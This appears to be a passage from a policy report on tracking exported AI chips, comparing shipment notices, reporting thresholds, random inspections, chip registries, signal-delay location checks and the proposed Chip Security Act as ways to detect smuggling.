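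Even prompt and accurate totals would miss most chip smuggling. In the Singapore case, both sides' totals would have agreed, and neither would have included Aperia's name. Officials can use totals to spot a country importing far more chips than its data centres could use, which is a reason to investigate, but they would need other records to find the buyer.

### Why the Schedule 1 record is not a fair comparison

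Both states had notified and declared 28 of 29 transfers of the most dangerous chemicals, those on Schedule 1, in the same year. Advance notice may well explain some of the difference, since two governments that have announced a shipment are more likely to remember to declare it.

But Schedule 1 differs from Schedules 2 and 3 in too many other ways. At the end of 2024, 28 facilities worldwide had to be declared for Schedule 1, compared with 857 for Schedules 2 and 3. Schedule 1 has no minimum quantity for states to interpret differently, and its declarations describe individual transfers, while those for Schedules 2 and 3 give totals that may combine dozens of companies' sales. The published figure for Schedule 1 also measures whether both states reported a transfer, while the other figure compares the quantities they reported.

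A better test would require advance notice for some Schedule 2 chemicals and compare them with similar chemicals that had no such requirement. The 70% figure is good evidence that national totals are hard to reconcile, but without such a test it only weakly supports the idea that advance notice would fix the problem. The IAEA's software matched only 25% of foreign nuclear transfers, even though those reports described individual transfers instead of national totals.

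### The CNAS draft rule

The most complete proposal for reporting chip transfers after the fact is Grunewald and Fist's draft rule. It would apply when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location within any three-month period, if a foreign company or place was involved. The previous owner would report by the end of the following month.

The report is a spreadsheet with one row for each item. Each row gives the serial number, product name, export-control category, new owner, operator of the new site and contact details, and shows whether the item is lost. The sender emails the spreadsheet to the Bureau of Industry and Security, along with the purchase order if there is one. Grunewald and Fist based the draft on an existing American rule for thermal imaging cameras and think the bureau could adopt it without new powers or a larger budget.

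The draft defines a change of location as any move from one address to another, even between two buildings of the same company, so it would cover a cloud company's moves between its own data centres in different countries. Leases and loans do not count as changes of ownership, but some mergers do.

The form asks for the dates the sender *expects* the transfer to begin and end. That wording would also suit an advance notice, and the bureau could turn the draft into one mainly by changing the deadline.

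The 100-item threshold would need clearer wording. The "items" belong to a U.S. category that includes boards and complete computers containing controlled chips, so an eight-chip server might count as one item, and so might a 72-chip rack. If a rack counts as one item, a company could move 100 racks, or 7,200 chips, without a report. Grunewald and Fist clearly want to track chips, so a final rule should state the threshold in chips or computing power.

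The draft does not specify whether a sale that takes a company over the threshold makes its earlier sales in the same three-month period reportable. Suppose a company sells 60 chips on 1 May and another 60 on 20 July, crossing the threshold with the second sale. If the May sale then becomes reportable, the report on it could arrive on 31 August, four months after the chips moved.

The threshold, counted in chips, is low enough that sellers would have had to report the sales in the smuggling cases described earlier. The Malaysian order was for about 2,400 chips, and the Singapore sales averaged 22 servers, or about 180 chips if each server held eight. However, a smuggler who knew the rule would have ordered differently.

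### The low-processing-performance exception

The AI Diffusion Rule used advance notice in its exception for small buyers, called Low Processing Performance (LPP). A company could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence if neither it nor its parent was based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 1,700 H100s, which Burga valued at $42.5 million.

The exception would have worked as follows:

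1. The buyer certifies that it has not already used up its yearly allowance, counting purchases from all sellers.
2. If a shipment reaches 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, the seller emails the bureau before sending it.
3. The seller ships directly to the buyer, because sales through distributors do not qualify.
4. Within 30 days of the export, the seller sends the bureau a copy of the buyer's certificate, even for a small shipment.
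5. The buyer tells the bureau when it has reached the yearly limit.

The notice in step 2 had no minimum period. A seller could have sent the email an hour before the flight, which would have given the bureau a record but no time to act. The certificates would have given the bureau the names of buyers whose shipments were too small to require advance notice.

LPP measured shipments by computing power. This works better over time than counting chips, because a threshold of 100 chips exempts more computing power with each new generation. For example, 100 of the chips in NVIDIA's GB200 racks have about two and a half times the computing power of 100 H100s. Each of these newer chips rates about 40,000 TPP, based on NVIDIA's published speeds, so a rack of 72 comes to about 2.9 million. Under LPP, one rack would have needed no notice, but two shipped together would have.

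LPP was never tested in practice, because the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the diffusion rule before rescinding it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that the bureau kept a separate exception for companies that make or store chips on their way to customers, but removed several others. LPP's design is still useful as a model, but nobody knows how many notices it would have produced or whether officials would have read them.

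### Splitting orders among shell companies

Suppose a smuggler sets up 50 shell companies, and each buys 99 chips a quarter. Every company stays below the CNAS threshold, yet together they receive

50 × 99 × 4 = 19,800 chips a year

without a single report. At the $50,000 per chip in the Malaysian case, the hardware would be worth about $990 million. Burga notes that smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, the 50 companies would cost $250,000, or 0.025% of the value of the chips.

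How well this works depends on whose transfers count towards the 100, which the CNAS draft leaves unclear. If the rule adds up each seller's transfers, a distributor that supplied all 50 companies would have to report the 4,950 chips it sold that quarter. The smuggler would then need many small sellers as well. If the rule counts each pair of buyer and seller separately, one distributor could supply all 50 companies without filing anything. Counting by seller is therefore safer, and it is easy because sellers know their own sales.

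LPP would have combined the purchases of all buyers with the same ultimate parent company. If one parent owned all 50 shells, their combined 19,800 chips would be almost twelve times the yearly limit of about 1,700. Under the CNAS threshold, they would total 4,950 chips a quarter, nearly 50 times the limit. Combining purchases by true owner would close the loophole if officials could identify that owner.

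Finding a company's real owner is often difficult. A company register may show only the directors and the immediate shareholder, who may be a lawyer or another company in a different country. Money-laundering rules in many countries focus on people who own more than 25% of a company, so five partners with 20% each may not appear. Someone can also control a shell company without owning any of it. The Malaysian broker helped a Chinese customer set up a company, and if a local person were paid to run such a company, the law might treat that person as its real owner.

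A rule could test for joint action as well as ownership. The diffusion rule's conditions for approved data centres referred to investors with "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert". That wording describes a smuggling network better than an ownership test does, but such an arrangement is harder to prove than a shareholding.

Officials could also add up deliveries by site. If all 50 companies rented space in the same data centre, the building's total would reveal them, so a smuggler would need to find many separate buildings. The American rule of November 2026 similarly limits remote access by Chinese customers to 12 million TPP across "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network. Even law-abiding companies arrange their business around a threshold. Morrison Foerster, for example, advises companies with several sites to check whether the government would count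 them together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

Another option is Burga's proposal to cut the yearly LPP limit to about 200 H100s for buyers in countries with a higher risk of diversion, unless the chips have approved security features. To move 140,000 chips, smugglers would need 83 shell companies at 1,700 chips per company, or 700 at 200 per company. The extra companies would still be cheap to register, but 700 fake businesses would be much harder to run without mistakes, and each would give a suspicious seller another chance to notice something wrong.

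American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers who split a deposit to avoid the report commit a crime even if the money is legal. A chip rule could also make it a crime to split a shipment to avoid giving notice, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that the chips reached China.

This only helps if officials can see the small sales. The simplest solution is to exempt small sales from advance notice but not from reporting. Each quarter, sellers could list the name, address and number of chips for every buyer below the threshold. Software could then look for new companies that share a telephone number or a director, or that keep ordering 99 chips. The list would come too late to stop the first shipments, but it could help officials catch later orders from smugglers who need a steady supply.

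### Random inspections

Inspectors can visit a random sample of deliveries instead of trying to judge each one from its paperwork. If they check a share *p* of all consignments, and smugglers divert *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If inspectors check 2% of consignments and 50 are diverted, each diverted consignment has a 98% chance of escaping inspection. The chance that all 50 escape is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so inspectors have about a 64% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that an inspection always reveals diversion.

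| Share inspected | 10 diverted | 50 diverted | 200 diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The 64% is less impressive than it sounds, because inspectors would catch only one of the 50 diverted consignments on average. Catching one is valuable if it exposes the rest, as it might when the same company bought all 50. If each consignment went to a separate shell company with no visible link to the others, the smuggler might lose only one.

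Visits can also miss diversion, as the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case suggest. If a visit reveals it only 30% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 50 falls from 64% to 26%.

Belfield's argument that random audits would be enough is much stronger for a secret data centre than for ordinary smuggling. To collect 100,000 chips in lots of 176, the number in 22 eight-chip servers, a smuggler would need about 568 diverted consignments. If inspectors checked 2% of consignments and always detected diversion, the chance that all 568 would get through would be about one in 100,000. With lots of 20 racks, the smuggler would need only about 70 consignments, and the chance that all of them would get through would rise to 24%. Inspectors should therefore check large consignments more often than small ones.

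Checking two per cent of the 12,500 large consignments would take 250 visits a year and cost $1.25 million, at the earlier estimate of $5,000 per visit. Checking two per cent of all 75,000 consignments would take 1,500 visits and cost $7.5 million.

Inspections cannot replace reporting, because a random sample must be drawn from a complete list. If a threshold keeps the 50 shell companies off the list, they have no chance of being inspected at any inspection rate. A quarterly list is enough if the chips are still in place when the inspector arrives, but if smugglers move them within days, inspectors need advance notice and another visit some weeks after delivery.

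### How the designs compare

The figures below use the example of 75,000 consignments, count only one leg of the journey and assume that only the sender files. The advance notices arrive two weeks before dispatch. LPP has no total because it would have applied only to small buyers.

| Design | Filings per year | When the authority hears | What a leak would reveal | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
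| Notice for every shipment | 75,000 | Two weeks before | Every buyer, site and planned date | Name a false end user |
| Notice above 100 chips per shipment | 12,500 | Two weeks before | Large deliveries and their dates | Split the order |
| Notice above 100 chips in three months | 12,500 to 75,000 | Two weeks before, once the total passes 100 | Large and regular buyers | Use several shell companies |
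| Grouped notice, renewed each quarter | 8,000, plus short dispatch messages | Two weeks before the first delivery | Buyers, sites and planned quantities, but few exact dates | Divert later deliveries |
| CNAS draft rule | 12,500 to 75,000, or fewer if sellers combine a month's sales | One to two months after | Buyers, sites and serial numbers, but no upcoming deliveries | Use shell companies, or move the chips before the report |
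| LPP exception | One certificate per shipment, plus notices for large ones | Just before large shipments, up to 30 days after small ones | Names of small buyers | Hide who owns the shell companies |
| Quarterly list of all transfers | Four per seller | Two to five months after | Every buyer and site, but no upcoming deliveries | Move the chips before the report |
| Yearly national totals | One per country | Three to 15 months after | Each country's purchases | Divert chips after they arrive |

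## Tracking the chip instead of the shipment

In the three smuggling cases described earlier, the chips went missing after an ordinary delivery to the declared buyer. It may therefore be better to track the chips themselves than their shipments. A government that always knew who held each chip, and where, would have little reason to require notice of shipments. It could learn this from a registry, location verification, or both.

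Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favour tracking chips, though they compare this with searching for secret data centres, not with shipment notices. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and a violator might not need a large building because developers are getting better at training one AI model across several sites. Chips, however, come from a few factories that inspectors can watch.

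### How a registry would work

1. The manufacturer gives each finished chip a serial number and files the number with the registry.
2. The registry's staff open an entry for the chip, with its owner and address.
3. When the owner sells the chip, the seller enters the buyer's name and the date. The buyer confirms delivery and gives the new address. An owner who moves chips between its own buildings also updates the address.
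4. Owners report chips that break, and say whether they scrapped them or sent them for repair.
5. Auditors visit each site from time to time and compare the chips there with the entries.

The database would be small enough to fit on a phone. Thirty million entries would cover the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by late 2025 and another year's production. At a kilobyte each, they would take up 30 gigabytes.

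Most proposals would have owners update the registry after a transfer. If the law required the seller to enter each sale two weeks before dispatch, the entry would serve as advance notice.

### How a ledger exposes a missing chip

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia reports the following for one quarter.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock on 1 January | 2,000 |
| Receipts: 20 racks of 72 chips | + 1,440 |
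| Dispatches: 20 eight-chip servers sold | − 160 |
| Scrapped | − 8 |
| **Expected closing stock on 31 March** | **3,272** |
| Auditors' count | 3,264 |
| **Missing** | **8** |

The missing chips would fill one server, which can be identified from the serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors also compare the recorded amounts of uranium and plutonium with the amounts they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal for nuclear material, but for chips it should be zero.

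Auditors can check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 1% of a site's chips are missing, an auditor who asks to see 300 chips by randomly chosen serial number has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. Auditors need to draw the serial numbers from the registry, because a sample taken from the racks can't include missing chips.

The calculation catches careless owners and simple theft. A dishonest owner can make the books balance with false entries.

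| False entry | Effect on the books | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave chips out of the opening stock | Nobody expects to find them | The original seller's invoices |
| Leave out a delivery | The expected stock is too low | The seller's entry for the same delivery |
| Report a sale to a shell company | The chips move to the shell company's account | An audit of the shell company |
| Report working chips as scrapped | The expected stock is too low | A demand to hand over the broken chips |
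| Show auditors replicas, or chips borrowed from another site | The count is too high | Switching the machines on, and auditing nearby sites on the same day |

Sales to shell companies are probably the most dangerous, because the buyer's and seller's accounts would agree. But some company still has to own the chips on paper and produce them when an auditor asks to see them. A smuggler can delay this by passing the chips through several companies, each of which needs an address and a plausible reason to buy.

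A new registry would be weakest on the chips that already exist when it opens. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the world's AI chips. That search covered only large, visible sites, so a government with legal powers would do better. But satellites reliably find only data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for around 10,000 H100s. If a company hid 5,000 chips when the registry opened, the registry would never list them as missing. New chips would avoid this problem if they were registered at the factory.

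### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification could replace some of the visits. The usual method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature with a matching public key. Only a device that holds the private key can produce a valid signature, and nobody can prepare one in advance because the number is new each time.
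4. The server measures how long the reply took and calculates the greatest possible distance to the chip.

If *t* is the time between question and answer and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* cannot exceed

d = c × t ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the limit to 400 kilometres, but a cautious inspector would use 600 because radio links can be faster than fibre.

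Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds, so a 4-millisecond reply proves that the device holding the key is not in China. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further.

Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. If a busy network adds 10 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the same chip is within 2,100 kilometres, which no longer rules out Hainan. The server can send the request again, since one fast reply is enough. A smuggler in China who forwards the request through a computer in Singapore gains nothing, because the signal still has to travel to China and back.

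The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply from the chip within about 1 millisecond to rule out that the chip had been moved across the border. The chip's own processing might take up most of that millisecond.

### Use on real hardware, and the limits

The largest use of location checks so far is Fleet Intelligence, free software that NVIDIA introduced in 2025. It now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software estimates a chip's location from signal delays and from data that the servers send about themselves (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

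On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also plans to keep visiting customers after delivery, so it evidently does not expect the software to replace inspections.

This shows that location software can run on a large number of commercial chips. It is much weaker evidence that the software can catch smugglers, because it has so far been optional, and a smuggler would choose not to use it. The 100,000 chips are also only about 1% of the roughly 10 million that NVIDIA had sold by late 2025.

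Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) passes on several limits that other sources have reported:

- **Accuracy.** Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of signal-delay checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Central Singapore is closer than that to the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, so the method could not reliably tell which of the two countries a chip was in.
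- **Older chips.** The signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on work only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That leaves out the H100 and H200.
- **Remote use.** A location check cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia without changing the result.
- **Deception.** An attacker with enough money and skill might make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

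Scher and Thiergart consider the private key the main security problem. Anyone who extracts it from a chip can put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will then respond in place of the chip in Shenzhen. If every chip has its own key, the attacker has to repeat the work for each one. That might deter a smuggler with thousands of chips, but perhaps not a government.

A more ordinary difficulty is that a chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or in China. If 2% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre are offline on a typical day, officials cannot investigate all 200. They could wait until a chip has been offline for 30 days, but a smuggler would then have 30 days before anyone investigated. If a whole rack went offline at once and stayed offline, officials would have reason to call the data centre much sooner.

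### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version unanimously in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered similar text as an addition to the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department could choose among several ways to verify that chips had not gone to a forbidden country:

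- **On-site audits.** Somebody periodically inspects or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- **Attestations.** An American company, its subsidiary or another firm that the department trusts periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips.
- **Location signals.** The chip answers a trusted server, as in the method above.
- **Other methods.** The department may accept anything else that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

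The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The text does not direct it to require physical changes to chips or remote "kill switches", and it exempts gaming processors and all chips inside the United States. The exemption for chips inside the country leaves a gap, because a buyer could take delivery at an American address and smuggle the chips out. If the department's records began at the border, they would not include those chips, so the department could not use them to tell that the chips were missing.

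The deadlines are long. The dates below assume that the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 with Huizenga's timetable.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which methods it plans to use | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and the duty to use one of the methods | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First study of possible improvements | 2 years | End of 2028 |
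| Last date to make those improvements compulsory | 2 years after the study | End of 2030 |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the original bill would have imposed the basic duty after 180 days. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the word "periodic", because inspections need to be random or at short notice. This criticism is fair, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly had time to set up replica servers before an inspector came.

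Huizenga's text is also less strict than the committee's in places. The committee version required companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a check failed to confirm a chip's location. Under his version, the final rule "may include" such a duty. Both versions let the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but neither requires one. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. Without it, auditors would have no list to choose sites from and no expected total to compare with their count.

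The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's staff had privately said the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster cosponsored the bill, so his account alone would not settle the matter.

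NVIDIA's announcement two and a half weeks later makes his account more believable, at least for new chips, though the association may still be right about older ones. But the bill does not depend on location signals, because the department could accept audits instead, and counting chips in a building is certainly feasible.

On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the act will probably become law. But Congress had not released the final text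 by 4 December, and it may differ from Huizenga's text on the deadlines and the record of chips.

### What treaty proposals ask for

An export-control agency mainly has to catch smugglers, whereas those enforcing a treaty on AI development would have to catch governments breaking it, and governments can hide whole data centres and order companies to lie.

A chip registry is among the most common ideas for such a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found a location registry in seven. Six would also track chip production, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade. Most of the proposals pay more attention to where chips are made and where they end up than to what happens in between.

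Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that they consider technically sufficient for new chips. Inspectors would follow every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They concede that a violator who needs only a few chips could more easily take them during transport. They also leave aside legal, commercial and political obstacles, which are likely to be the hardest part of persuading a country to let foreign inspectors into its factories.

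For existing chips, Scher and Thiergart would start by sending inspectors to data centres, which could happen now. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Remote location checks would need better protection against tampering, but they would be less intrusive because they can reveal a chip's general area without anyone entering the building. Attaching a small secure processor to existing chips might bring older models into the system. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one such device in less than two years.

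More ambitious hardware would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely measure their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of them were in use. Hardware controls are practical because so few companies produce the chips, and that may no longer be true by then. He argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can tell afterwards that someone has done so. The IAEA uses seals in this way. This would lower the technical standard, but inspectors would still have to visit to check the seals.

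### Whether tracking makes advance notice unnecessary

There is a strong case for dropping advance notice for new chips that go to ordinary data centres. A notice covers only one journey, not what the buyer does with the chips afterwards. A location check can run every day for years at almost no cost, while an inspector's visit might cost $5,000. The registry would already contain the buyer, the site and the serial numbers, so a separate notice would mostly repeat them.

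Tracking could also have helped with the Malaysian shell company, whose chips left the data centre some weeks after delivery. If the chips had been required to respond to a server in Singapore, they would have stopped responding or responded too slowly after the move.

Tracking the chip is weakest before anyone switches it on, because a chip in a crate cannot answer a server. Suppose a seller dispatches 20 racks containing 1,440 chips on 1 May, and the buyer has until 31 May to install them. If a smuggler flies them to China on 8 May and never connects them to the internet, officials will see only that the chips have failed to report by the end of the month, more than three weeks after the flight.

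Even to notice this, officials need to know that the chips have left the factory and when the chips should start responding. A record filed on the day of dispatch would be enough. Advance notice would also give officials the chance to hold the shipment or to have an inspector in the warehouse before 8 May. A country with its own inspectors might be able to arrange the visit using only the dispatch record. The extra two weeks would be more useful to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has six officers for much of Asia.

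A government could therefore require advance notice only where tracking is weak. Buyers whose existing chips answer regularly could receive more of the same model without notice, while shipments to new buyers and buyers without the software would still require it. If nine-tenths of the 75,000 consignments in the earlier example went to buyers with a good record, notices would fall to 7,500. A patient smuggler could build a good record with the first few deliveries, so large or unusual orders should still require notice.

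Tracking older chips depends more on paperwork, because an H100 that cannot sign a location report is visible only when an auditor sees it or its owner reports a sale. The duty in Huizenga's draft of the Chip Security Act arises when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stayed with the same owner would not be covered. Requiring advance notice of second-hand sales could cover these chips when they move, but the paperwork would fall on small dealers, for whom it is most expensive. A quarterly list of sales might be a reasonable compromise, since the oldest chips are the least useful for developing large AI models.

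Some chips come from makers outside the scheme. NVIDIA can install its software only on its own products, and the US government cannot make Huawei sign location reports. A country that imports AI servers could still require notice of every delivery, whoever made the chips, because a notice needs only the names of the two companies, the model and the quantity. Neither system would cover Huawei chips that stay in China unless the Chinese government agreed to take part.
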